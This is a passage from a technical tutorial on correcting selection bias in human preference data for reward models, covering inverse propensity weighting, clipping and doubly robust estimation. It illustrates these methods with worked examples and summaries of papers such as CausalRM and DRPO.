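Adjusting for more recorded variables does not always help, because some of them are consequences of the responses. Suppose a good chatbot solves 80% of users' problems and a poor one solves 40%. Users approve of either chatbot 90% of the time when it solves their problem and 20% when it doesn't.

| | Good chatbot | Poor chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, problem solved | 90% | 90% |
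| Approval, problem not solved | 20% | 20% |
| Approval, all users | 76% | 48% |

An analyst who adjusts for whether the problem was solved will find no difference between the chatbots, because the better one is better only in that it solves more problems.

Adjusting for a consequence can also create a new bias. Conversation length depends on both response quality and the user's patience. Among conversations of equal length, those with a worse chatbot may have come from more patient users, so the comparison is no longer between similar users.

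Petrova and colleagues had a language model rate each conversation for goal achievement and user engagement, but they used the ratings only to describe the data, not to compute the rankings. Adjusting for response length also requires care. Length is part of what raters judge, so the adjustment changes the question to one about which response would win if both were equally long.

Timing helps show which variables the responses could have affected. The task instructions, the forum, the rater's age and the conversation so far are fixed before the rater sees the two responses, so the responses cannot have affected them. They might have affected anything recorded afterwards, including the user's next message.

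## Weighting comparisons by their chance of being collected

Post-stratification gives every rater in a group the same weight. Inverse propensity weighting extends the idea to individual comparisons, weighting each one by the inverse of its propensity, or chance of entering the labelled data. A comparison with a 10% chance of being labelled counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for similar comparisons that nobody labelled.

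### Coding and chat

Suppose a company shows its users 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer from model A and one from model B. Half the prompts are about coding and half are casual chat. Users prefer A in 80% of the coding pairs and 40% of the chat pairs, so A's true win rate is 60%. But users label 40% of the coding pairs and only 10% of the chat pairs.

| | Coding | Chat | All |
|---|---|---|---|
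| Pairs shown | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Labels | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Labels for A | 160 | 20 | 180 (72%) |
| Weight per label | 2.5 | 10 | |
| Total weight | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Weight for A | 400 | 200 | 600 (60%) |

A's win rate is 72% in the raw labels because four fifths of them concern coding. Weighting restores the equal split and recovers the true rate of 60%.

A reward model that can distinguish coding prompts from chat prompts could learn both the 80% and the 40% without weights, since whether a comparison gets labelled here depends only on the prompt type. Weights matter when one number has to cover both types, such as a single bonus for a stylistic feature that distinguishes A from B. That bonus would be 0.94 with the raw labels and 0.41 with the weighted ones.

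The correction makes the estimate noisier, because half of it now depends on 50 labels. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size, which for weights $w_i$ is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1{,}000^2}{200\times 2.5^2+50\times 10^2}=160.$$

The 250 labels therefore provide about as much information as 160 labels from randomly chosen pairs. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for 250 random labels. The raw estimate has the smallest standard error (2.8 points), but it is 12 points too high.

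### Why the weighted loss has the right average

Let the target population consist of $N$ comparisons, and let $z_i$ be everything recorded about comparison $i$ apart from the verdict. Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the Bradley–Terry loss on the verdict that the rater gave or would have given. The target loss is the average of all $N$ of these, but only the labelled comparisons are available. Let $O_i$ be 1 if comparison $i$ has a label and 0 otherwise, and let $e_i=P(O_i=1\mid z_i)$ be its propensity. The weighted loss is

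$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{O_i}{e_i}\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

Unlabelled comparisons contribute nothing to this sum. For any one comparison, the expected contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{O_i}{e_i}\,\ell_i(\theta)\,\Big|\,z_i\right]=\frac{P(O_i=1\mid z_i)}{e_i}\;\mathbb{E}[\ell_i(\theta)\mid z_i]=\mathbb{E}[\ell_i(\theta)\mid z_i].$$

The propensity cancels, so the weighted loss equals the target loss on average for any parameters $\theta$. The first step requires that whether a comparison gets labelled not depend on the verdict once we know $z_i$, which fails if users mostly rate the answers that annoy them. Weighting also needs overlap, since no weight can make up for a kind of comparison that never gets a label.

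If the target population differs from the comparisons that users saw, the weight becomes the density ratio $p_T(z)/p_S(z)$, which is how common comparisons like $z$ are in the target population divided by how common they are in the labelled data. When $z$ is just the rater's group, this ratio is the post-stratification weight $P_s/S_s$.

### Film ratings, songs and coats

Survey statisticians and medical researchers had long used such weights before *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied them to recommender systems. People tend to watch and rate films they expect to like, so a site collects few ratings of films that people would hate. In a preference dataset, a comparison that nobody labelled is like a film that a user never rated.

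The first test of the method used a table of film ratings that had been filled in completely, so the true errors were known. The test revealed 5% of the table, with high ratings more likely to appear, and evaluated two flawed sets of predictions. One set had five stars in place of some one-star ratings, and the other had five stars in place of the same number of four-star ratings. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. Averaging over the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better. Weighting by the known propensities recovered the true errors almost exactly.

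They then trained models on ratings that people had chosen to give, and tested them on ratings of randomly chosen items. For songs on Yahoo, weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. For coats in a simulated online shop, it cut the error only from 1.20 to 1.09.

The two experiments estimated propensities differently. For the songs, the researchers set aside 5% of the random ratings and used them to estimate how much more likely people were to rate songs they liked. For the coats, they used recorded facts, such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour, to predict which coats people would rate. Preference pools rarely come with a random sample, so the smaller gain on the coats is probably the better guide to how much weighting can help them, although the datasets differ in other ways too.

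### Three different propensities

A comparison passes through several stages before it reaches a pool, and researchers use the word "propensity" for the probabilities at each of them.

| Propensity | Question | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | How likely was this model to answer, and to write this text? | The rule that assigned models to prompts, and the model's own probabilities |
| Source | How likely is a comparison with this text to have come from this source? | A classifier trained to recognise the source |
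| Rating | How likely were users to rate this response once they saw it? | Logs of rated and unrated responses |

A weight for one stage leaves selection at the other stages uncorrected. Suppose a company generates chat and coding pairs in a ratio half that of the target population, and its users are a quarter as likely to label a chat pair as a coding pair. Each chat label should count eight times as much as a coding label. A developer who looked only at the rating logs would count it four times as much, correcting for which pairs users label but not for which pairs the company generates.

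#### Writing

The chance that a comparison is collected is easiest to find when software assigns the models. Chatbot Arena draws two models for each visitor, and *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site favoured evenly matched models, which take more votes to separate. To rank the models, the paper divides each vote's Bradley–Terry loss by the probability of drawing that pair. The resulting scores best fit a tournament in which every pair meets equally often. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) still uses such weights on Arena votes. The site changes its sampling as models come and go, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), so an analyst needs the probability that applied when each vote took place. Even exact probabilities correct only the mix of models, because visitors still choose their own prompts and decide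 whether to vote.

The probability of a particular text matters in a different problem. As reinforcement learning changes a language model, its responses drift away from the ones that raters judged. To keep the reward model accurate, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain it on the original comparisons with the weight

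$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y^w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y^l\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities that the old and new versions of the language model assign to each response. In a summarisation task with a small language model, the method raised the share of summaries that beat a reference from 62.9% to 73.6%. A larger reward model stood in for human judges.

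The weights probably explain little of this gain. To limit noise, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, which makes them nearly equal. Even a ratio of $e^{100}$ becomes a weight of only 1.11. Their method also penalized drift from the latest version of the language model instead of the original. In single training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning won 59.6% of the time, and the new penalty alone raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two rounds of training and 71.7% with three.

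The main obstacle to using this weight on a pooled dataset is that it requires the old model's probability for every response. A Reddit comment has no such probability, and outsiders usually can't compute one for a closed model such as GPT-4.

#### Source

A classifier can estimate the density ratio without any access to the models. It needs examples of prompts and responses from the target population, but these don't need verdicts. The procedure has four steps:

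1. Collect unlabelled comparisons that represent the target population.
2. Train a classifier on equal numbers of these and of comparisons from the pool.
3. For each comparison in the pool, take the classifier's probability $q(z)$ that it came from the target population, and compute the weight $q(z)/(1-q(z))$.
4. Check the effective sample size, limit any extreme weights, and train the reward model on the weighted loss.

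The formula in the third step follows from Bayes' rule. With equal numbers of target and pool examples, $q=p_T/(p_T+p_S)$, so $q/(1-q)=p_T/p_S$. If the numbers are unequal, the weight is $q/(1-q)$ times the ratio of pool examples to target examples.

| Classifier's probability | 50% | 80% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 4 | 99 | 999 |

When a classifier is nearly certain, an error of less than one percentage point in its predicted probability can change a weight tenfold. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proves that a classifier close enough to the best possible one gives usable weights if the analyst truncates the extreme values.

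Poor overlap limits the effective sample size, and a better classifier cannot remove that limit. Sun and colleagues could distinguish responses by the base Qwen2.5-7B from those by its instruction-tuned version 96.8% of the time. If the errors were equally common in both directions, 10,000 responses from the base version, weighted to represent the tuned one, would have an effective sample size of at most about 340. Giving the classifier only features that affect the reward, as in the overlap check, can raise the effective sample size.

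In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) at Meta used a multiclass classifier to weight a model of advertising clicks. They wanted to predict clicks on ads that several candidate systems would choose, but the logs contained ads that the current system had chosen. Weighting helped them pick the best candidate, both in a simulation and on real traffic. In the simulation, it helped most when overlap was low. They also measured the share of each candidate's output that looked unlike anything in the logs. Where that share was large, they recommended a live experiment instead of an estimate from old data. The equivalent for a preference pool would be to collect new comparisons.

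Weighting sources changes the mix of texts but not who rated them. If GPT-4 judged every chat comparison in a source, giving those comparisons more weight makes the reward model reflect GPT-4's preferences about chat more strongly, and these may differ from the target population's preferences.

#### Rating

To estimate the rating propensity, an analyst trains a model on every response that users saw to predict which ones they rated. In the coding and chat example, this just means dividing 200 by 500 and 50 by 500. With more features, logistic regression is a common choice, and Schnabel and colleagues used it for the coats.

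The model should include any variable that affects both whether a comparison gets rated and which response is preferred. A variable that affects only whether a comparison gets rated, such as whether the buttons were visible without scrolling, makes the weights more uneven without removing any bias.

The company that runs a chatbot can weight comparisons by their chance of being collected, but an analyst with only a merged pool can't, because the pool has no rows for the responses that users ignored.

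### When a few comparisons dominate

If some comparisons have tiny propensities, a few verdicts can determine most of the loss. The simplest remedy is clipping, which caps every weight. The table shows how a cap of 5 changes the coding and chat example, and what happens if the developer underestimates the labelling rate for chat.

| | Coding weight | Chat weight | Estimate for A | Effective sample size |
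|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 1 | 72% | 250 |
| Correct weights | 2.5 | 10 | 60% | 160 |
| Weights capped at 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 67% | 225 |
| Chat labelling rate taken as 5% | 2.5 | 20 | 53% | 106 |

Clipping the weights moves the estimate part of the way back towards the raw 72%. Here it increases the total error, because it adds almost 7 percentage points of bias and lowers the standard error only from 3.7 to 3.0. With a tenth as many labels, clipping would lower the standard error from 11.8 to 9.4, and the typical total error would be about the same with or without it. Clipping is therefore most useful when there are few labels or the largest weights are much more extreme than they are here. Because the choice of cap can change the result, a developer should try several caps and report how much the estimate varies.

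If a developer assumed a chat labelling rate of 20% instead of 10%, the estimate would be the same as with the cap, about 7 points off. Assuming 5% would cause an equally large error in the other direction and also cut the effective sample size to 106. This fits Schnabel and colleagues' advice that overestimating small propensities can help. The raw labels are off by 12 points, so propensities that are wrong by a factor of two can still be better than none.

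The estimate so far is normalised, meaning that it divides by the total weight, whereas the formula for the weighted loss divides by $N$. Normalising reduces the noise caused by chance variation in the total weight. If 60 chat pairs happened to be labelled instead of 50, the total weight would be 1,100. Dividing by 1,000 could then give A a win rate of up to 110%, while dividing by 1,100 caps it at 100%. Normalising introduces a small bias because the total weight is random, but this bias shrinks as the data grows. In one of the film-rating tests, normalising cut the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.031 to 0.012 and left its average almost unchanged.

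It also matters when the weights are capped. Without it, the capped weights in the example would give A a win rate of 50%, because they add up to only 750.

Normalising the weights within each small batch can change which reward model fits best, because a heavily weighted comparison then counts for less when it shares a batch with other heavily weighted ones. Dividing the whole loss by a constant does not change the best fit.

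Estimated propensities can work better than exact ones for a similar reason. If 60 of the 500 chat pairs get labels, the estimated rate is 12%, each label gets a weight of 500/60 (about 8.3), and the chat labels again represent exactly 500 pairs. Schnabel and colleagues saw this effect in their simulations. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, suggest estimating the probabilities even when researchers assigned texts to readers at random and so know the exact probabilities.

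Two other approaches avoid relying entirely on propensities. One adds an outcome model, as in doubly robust estimation. The other learns the weights from a small trusted sample. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) applies this second approach to reward models.

### CausalRM

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, March 2026) applies rating propensities to reward models trained on clicks, copies and upvotes. This feedback is cheap to collect, but users mostly give it on responses they feel strongly about, and some of it is mistaken. *CausalRM* weights each example using the probability that a user gives feedback on that response. It also models how errors arise and corrects for them with a modified loss.

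A standard correction for label errors shows how the two parts can fit together. Suppose each verdict has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped at random. Write $\ell(L)$ for the loss on the recorded verdict and $\ell(1-L)$ for the loss on the opposite one. The corrected loss is

$$\tilde\ell(L)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(L)-\varepsilon\,\ell(1-L)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The corrected loss equals the loss on the true verdict when averaged over the random flips. With a 10% error rate, the recorded verdict gets a weight of 1.125 and the opposite verdict gets −0.125. If the comparison also has a 10% chance of being rated, these weights become 11.25 and −1.25. Correcting for errors therefore makes large weights even larger, and the result depends on two estimated probabilities instead of one.

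Wang and colleagues report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. Both benchmarks test whether a language model avoids giving harmful answers, so they measure the reward model only indirectly, through the language model trained with it by reinforcement learning. A reward model could raise these scores by favouring refusals, even if it predicted users' other preferences no better. The gains are therefore weak evidence that the weights corrected selection bias.

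The percentages may also be relative. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by many of the same researchers, describes a rise from 0.7654 to 0.8827 on WildGuardMix as a 15.3% improvement, although the absolute gain is 11.7 percentage points.

The companion paper tests propensity weighting more directly. The researchers took three datasets with known ratings and simulated users who copied some of the responses they liked and none of those they disliked. They then trained reward models that treated every uncopied response as disliked. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

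| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weights | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |

Weighting made the reward model worse on HelpSteer and hardly changed it on UltraFeedback. The root-mean-square errors imply higher weighted scores than those reported for UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, about 0.20 and 0.70, so the size of those two gains is uncertain. The researchers attribute the method's weakness to false negatives. Many users in the simulation liked a response without copying it, and the training data recorded this as dislike. Propensity weighting changes how much these labels count but doesn't correct them.

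Yang and colleagues also call their reward model CausalRM, but theirs is a different method that does not weight comparisons.

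## Doubly robust estimation

An outcome model can estimate a preference rate without weights. It predicts the verdict for every comparison, labelled or not, and the analyst averages the predictions. If the predictions are wrong, the average usually is too. A doubly robust estimator uses the recorded verdicts to correct this average. It measures the outcome model's error on each labelled comparison, then weights these errors by inverse propensity so that they represent all the comparisons.

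Let $\hat m(z_i)$ be the predicted chance that the rater prefers A, $\hat e_i$ the estimated propensity, and $L_i$ the verdict, which is 1 if the rater preferred A. As before, $O_i$ is 1 if the comparison has a label. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat m(z_i)+\frac{O_i}{\hat e_i}\big(L_i-\hat m(z_i)\big)\right].$$

In the coding and chat example, A's true win rate is 60%, but its win rate in the raw labels is 72%. Suppose a careless analyst uses an outcome model that predicts 50% for every pair, or sets every pair's propensity to 25%, the overall labelling rate.

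| Outcome model | Propensity model | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (80% coding, 40% chat) | Right (40% coding, 10% chat) | 60% | 0 | 60% |
| Right | Flat 25% | 60% | 0 | 60% |
| Flat 50% | Right | 50% | +10 | 60% |
| Flat 50% | Flat 25% | 50% | +22 | 72% |

In the third row, A won 160 of the 200 coding labels, 60 more than the flat model predicts. Each coding label counts 2.5 times, so those 60 extra wins add 150. A won 20 of the 50 chat labels, 5 fewer than predicted. Each chat label counts ten times, so this shortfall removes 50 wins. The net gain of 100 wins across 1,000 pairs accounts for the missing 10 points.

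When both models are wrong, the estimate returns to the raw 72%. This is slightly worse than using the flat outcome model alone, which was 10 points off. The method needs only one of the two models to be right, but it offers no protection when both are wrong.

### Why the errors multiply

Consider comparisons with a true preference rate $m$ and a true propensity $e$. The outcome model is off by $\hat m-m$. A share $e$ of the comparisons have labels, and each label counts $1/\hat e$ times, so on average the correction removes a fraction $e/\hat e$ of the error. The remaining bias is

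$$(\hat m-m)\left(1-\frac{e}{\hat e}\right).$$

If either factor is zero, the bias is zero. With both flat models, the coding pairs contribute −30 points times −0.6, or +18, and the chat pairs contribute +10 points times 0.6, or +6. These average to the 12 points of bias in the last row of the table.

Halving both factors cuts the bias to a quarter, or 3 points. With the same models, the outcome model alone would be 5 points off and the weights alone would be 6 points off. Two mediocre models can therefore do better together than either does alone, provided that neither is too far off. The estimate is also correct if at least one model is right about each kind of comparison. For example, an analyst could have the wrong preference rate for coding and the wrong propensity for chat and still get 60%.

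A good outcome model also reduces noise. If it explained half of the variation in verdicts within each prompt type, the standard error in the example would fall from 3.7 to 2.8 percentage points. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) uses this property to reduce the number of human ratings needed. A language model rates every response, people rate a random subset, and the human ratings correct the model's. If the model's ratings explain 70% of the variation in human ratings, 2,000 model ratings and 65 human ratings are about as informative as 200 human ratings alone. If the model's ratings explain none of the variation, adding more of them does not help.

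### Sample splitting

The correction works only if the outcome model's errors on the labelled comparisons resemble its errors elsewhere. A flexible model can violate this condition by memorising the verdicts it was trained on. Its errors on those comparisons are then zero, so the correction is also zero and the model's predictions for the unlabelled comparisons go uncorrected.

The standard remedy is cross-fitting. The analyst splits the data into, for example, five parts, fits both models on four of them, and computes the predictions and corrections on the fifth. This is repeated with each part held out in turn, so the models are never applied to comparisons they were fitted on. Comparisons that share a prompt should stay in the same part, since a model could otherwise memorise the prompt.

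Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, used cross-fitting to rank language models. In simulations with 1,000 prompts, they compared averages of an outcome model's predictions with doubly robust estimates based on the same model. The doubly robust correction reduced the error in average win rates by about 60% and raised the coverage of 95% confidence intervals from 17% to 94%. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, the two methods gave similar scores, but the uncorrected intervals had almost no width, making the ranking look far more certain than it was.

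### Texts with numerical ratings

Lin and colleagues brought doubly robust estimation to language model training in 2024. Their data consists of single texts with numerical ratings, such as how hateful a reader found a comment, rather than comparisons of texts. They aim to train a language model $f$ whose texts a typical reader would rate highly.

Let $P_f(X)$ be the probability that the model writes text $X$, and $P_R(X)$ the probability that the study showed readers that text. The outcome model $\hat g$ predicts the rating $Y$. It also scores extra texts $\tilde X_j$ from a fixed language model with probabilities $P_0$, which need no human ratings. Each of the $n$ rated texts gets the weight $w_i=P_f(X_i)/P_R(X_i)$, and each of the $m$ extra texts gets the weight $v_j=P_f(\tilde X_j)/P_0(\tilde X_j)$. The estimated average rating is

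$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,\big(Y_i-\hat g(X_i)\big)+\frac1m\sum_j v_j\,\hat g(\tilde X_j).$$

The second sum is the outcome model's prediction, and the first corrects it. Training adjusts $f$ to maximize the total. When researchers assign texts to readers at random, they know $P_R$, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the outcome model is. They can even train the outcome model on confounded data from elsewhere.

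Lin and colleagues compared the doubly robust method with weighting alone, with an outcome model alone, and with ordinary fine-tuning on the texts. GPT-4 judged the results on 2,000 prompts per dataset. On social media comments labelled for hate speech, the doubly robust method beat fine-tuning and the outcome model alone. It also did better than weighting, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

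The second dataset came from an experiment in which people read short texts about the Hong Kong protests and rated how strongly the US should support the protesters. Weighting alone did best, with an estimated rating of 26.0, compared with 25.2 for the doubly robust method, 24.5 for ordinary fine-tuning, and 22.3 for training on the outcome model's predictions alone. The ratings were hard to predict from the texts, and the outcome model, a linear regression on word categories, probably added more noise than it removed.

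One robustness test reversed the sign of every Hong Kong rating used to train the outcome model. The method that used this model alone got significantly worse, while the doubly robust method improved. In theory, the reversal should leave the doubly robust method's average unchanged and increase its noise, so the improvement is unexplained. The reversal also differs from real selection because nobody chose what to read.

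The experiments did not fully meet the theorem's assumptions, either. Lin and colleagues replaced the known assignment probabilities with estimates from a fine-tuned language model because these worked better in practice. The guarantee therefore depends on the quality of those estimates.

### Doubly Robust Preference Optimization

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced Doubly Robust Preference Optimization (DRPO), which extends the idea to comparisons. A policy here is a language model viewed as a set of probabilities for each possible response. In every comparison, the reference policy $\pi_0$ generated the two responses independently. DRPO estimates how often raters would prefer a response from a new policy $\pi$ to one from $\pi_0$, then trains $\pi$ to increase that rate.

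For a prompt $X$ with responses $Y$ and $Y'$, let $L$ be 1 if the rater preferred $Y$. The preference model $\hat g(x,y,y')$, which is the outcome model here, predicts the chance that $y$ beats $y'$. The direct estimator has the new policy write a fresh response $y$ and predicts how it would do against each recorded one:

$$\hat p_{\text{direct}}=\frac{1}{2n}\sum\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(X,y,Y)+\hat g(X,y,Y')\big].$$

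The importance-sampling estimator needs no preference model. It gives each winning response a weight equal to how much likelier the new policy is to write it. Writing $w=\pi(Y\mid X)/\hat\pi_0(Y\mid X)$, and $w'$ for the same ratio for $Y'$, it is

$$\hat p_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{2n}\sum\big[w\,L+w'\,(1-L)\big].$$

The combined estimator adds a weighted average of the preference model's errors to the direct one:

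$$\hat p_{\text{DR}}=\hat p_{\text{direct}}+\frac{1}{2n}\sum(w-w')\big(L-\hat g(X,Y,Y')\big).$$

A prompt with two possible responses, A and B, shows how the three behave. Raters prefer A 70% of the time. The reference policy writes each response half the time, while the new policy writes A 80% of the time. If a comparison between identical responses counts as half a win, the new policy's true win rate against the reference policy is 56%.

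| Preference model | Assumed reference policy | Direct | Importance sampling | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 50% for every pair | Right | 50% | 56% | 56% |
| Right | Writes A 80% of the time | 56% | 50% | 56% |
| 50% for every pair | Writes A 80% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Xu and colleagues assume coverage, a form of overlap that limits how much likelier the new policy is to write any text than either the true or the estimated reference policy.

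Under this assumption, they prove that the mean squared error of the combined estimator is

$$V_{\min}+O\!\left(\frac{\delta_g+\delta_\pi}{n}\right)+O\big(\delta_g^2\,\delta_\pi^2\big).$$

$V_{\min}$ is the smallest error that any well-behaved estimator could achieve with $n$ comparisons, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The typical error is $\delta_g$ for the preference model and $\delta_\pi$ for the ratio $\hat\pi_0/\pi_0$. The last term is the squared bias, which more data reduces only if it improves one of the models.

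Their bounds on the trained policy's performance contain a similar product. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the upper bound on lost performance is proportional to the reward model's error for ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model, and to the reference policy's error for DPO. For DRPO, the bound depends on the product of the two errors. If both errors are 0.1, the relevant term is 0.01 for DRPO instead of 0.1, ignoring constants. Because these are only upper bounds, and the constants can be large when coverage is poor, the theorem does not guarantee that DRPO does better on any given dataset.

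### Film reviews, summaries and dialogue

Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on IMDb film reviews, where they could deliberately make the preference model or the reference policy wrong. A small language model completed reviews from their first five words, and a sentiment classifier decided the preferences. A new policy trained with DPO beat the reference policy 68.1% of the time. They ran 500 simulations with each combination of right and wrong models. The wrong preference model gave random numbers between 0 and 1, and the wrong reference policy was the language model before fine-tuning. The error was much larger when both were wrong, and it barely fell beyond 800 comparisons.

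They repeated the test with a larger model, with 7 billion parameters. The table converts their mean squared errors to typical errors in percentage points.

| Comparisons | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Only the reference policy right | 15.8 | 13.7 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Only the preference model right | 25.9 | 14.6 | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| Both wrong | 51.5 | 26.3 | 20.8 | 21.4 |

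Having one model correct helps a great deal, as expected from the theory. But when only the reference policy is correct, the error levels off at about 13 points, although under the theorem it should keep falling towards zero. A likely reason is that Xu and colleagues capped the ratios at 100 in this case. Capping reduces noise but leaves some of the preference model's error uncorrected.

The range used in training was much tighter, from 0.04 to 2.5. A response that the new policy is 100 times more likely to write than the reference policy therefore gets a weight of only 2.5. This makes training stable but reduces the protection against a wrong preference model.

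They trained policies on two datasets, TL;DR and HH-RLHF. TL;DR contains Reddit posts to summarise, and its reference policy is wrong because it was fitted to a filtered part of the data. The first column of results below gives DRPO's win rate against each of seven DPO variants on TL;DR, with a GPT-4o model as judge. The second gives each method's win rate against its own starting model after training on HH-RLHF. The win rates in the second column come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo judges the responses, and are adjusted for response length.

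| Method | DRPO's win rate against it, TL;DR | Its win rate against the starting model, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% | 92.2% |
| rDPO | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| DRPO | | 86.4% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 85.1% |
| RSO | 69.5% | 80.6% |
| IPO | 98.5% | 78.3% |
| ORPO | 57.5% | 75.9% |
| CPO | 90.0% | 73.6% |

Xu, Ye and colleagues, in *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*, their slides on the method, put ordinary DPO at 83.9% on the second test.

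DRPO beat every DPO variant on TL;DR. This fits the theory, since DPO depends on the reference policy, but other differences could also explain the result. DRPO generates new responses throughout training and has a preference model judge them, whereas DPO and most of its variants learn from a fixed set. The variants also ran with default or previously suggested settings. Comparing DRPO with a version that uses only the direct estimator would show how much the correction adds.

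DRPO's results on HH-RLHF are mixed. Dr. DPO did clearly better than DRPO, and rDPO did slightly better. Both are designed for mislabelled comparisons, which Xu and colleagues think are common in this dataset. On prompts from HH-RLHF itself, DRPO did best of the methods compared there when it used a more general preference model that does not assume Bradley–Terry. With a Bradley–Terry model, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning 57% of the time but only matched DPO.

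### What changes in a pool

A pool has no single reference policy. UltraFeedback's responses came from 17 language models and SHP's from Reddit users. In principle, the reference policy can be a mixture of all the writers. When the true policy is unknown, Xu and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a language model on the recorded responses. But small errors in the fitted model accumulate over a long response. If its log-probability is off by 0.01 in the same direction on every token, the weight for a 400-token response is wrong by a factor of about 55.

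Pairing rules cause a separate error, even when the reference policy is correct. In the example with responses A and B, suppose a source drops pairs of identical responses, so that A is always paired with B. Each response still makes up half the data, and the assumed reference policy is still right. With the flat preference model, however, the combined estimate is 62% instead of 56%. The formula assumes that the two responses are drawn independently, but here the first response determines the second. UltraInteract's pairs of correct and incorrect solutions violate the same assumption. When it is violated, the estimate is right only if the preference model is correct.

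DRPO also cannot correct for who gave the verdicts. In the earlier jargon example, 36% of the target population prefers the jargon-heavy answer, but the figure in the data is 60% because experts are overrepresented among the raters. A preference model fitted to this data predicts 60%, so its errors average zero and the correction leaves the estimate at 60%. Even if the preference model predicted the true 36%, the recorded verdicts would exceed its predictions by 24 points on average, and the correction would add those points, returning the estimate to the biased 60%.

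If the data records expertise, a different doubly robust estimator can handle it. It needs a sample of comparisons from the target population, with rater groups but no verdicts, and the density ratio $\hat w(z)$ between the target and the pool:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{target}}\hat m(z_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{pool}}\hat w(z_i)\big(L_i-\hat m(z_i)\big).$$

Here $z$ includes the rater's group as well as the texts. Experts make up a tenth of the target population but half of the raters, so each expert gets a weight of 0.2 and every other rater gets 1.8. Suppose the model predicts 50% for everyone. After weighting, the experts' deviations from that prediction add 4 points and the other raters' deviations subtract 18, which gives the correct 36%.

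The correction works only on the parts of the target that the pool covers. Suppose a fifth of the target consists of red-team prompts that no one in the relevant group has judged, and the outcome model is 10 points off on them. The estimate will be 2 points off however good the weights are, because the pool contains no verdicts on those prompts that could reveal the error.

Frauen and colleagues avoid text probabilities by treating each language model as an item to rank. Their propensity is the chance that a particular pair of models is compared on a particular prompt. An analyst can estimate this from a pool that records which model wrote each response, even if the responses came from many different policies. The method ranks the models in the pool, which can show whether a source's raters favour certain models, but it does not give a reward for a new response. It still needs overlap, and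 whether a verdict is missing must not depend on anything the data leaves out.

### Doubly robust losses for reward models

The same correction can go into the loss that trains a reward model. Recommender-systems researchers have used such losses for years. *DUET* (2025), which predicts clicks, lists versions of these losses that reduce variance or share information between related tasks.

For Bradley–Terry training, the doubly robust loss is equivalent to replacing each verdict with

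$$\tilde L_i=\hat m(z_i)+\frac{O_i}{\hat e_i}\big(L_i-\hat m(z_i)\big)$$

and using the usual loss. This could suit a pool because the outcome model can take the source and the rater's group as inputs, while the reward model sees only the texts and learns the average across the target population.

The new labels can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. For a chat pair with a predicted preference of 40% and a propensity of 10%, the label is 6.4 if the rater preferred A, −3.6 if the rater preferred B, and 0.4 if nobody labelled the pair. These labels average to the right value across many pairs, which is enough to estimate a win rate. But a large network can fit individual pairs, and with a label of 6.4 it can lower the loss without limit by pushing the two rewards further apart. Clipping, early stopping or a smaller model can prevent this, but each changes what the reward model learns.

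Wang and colleagues included doubly robust losses in their 2026 experiments with simulated copying, described earlier. The table shows the R² scores for these losses alongside those for the unweighted and weighted losses. The stabilised doubly robust loss comes from research on recommender systems and is designed to limit the damage from very small propensities.

| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
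|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weights | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
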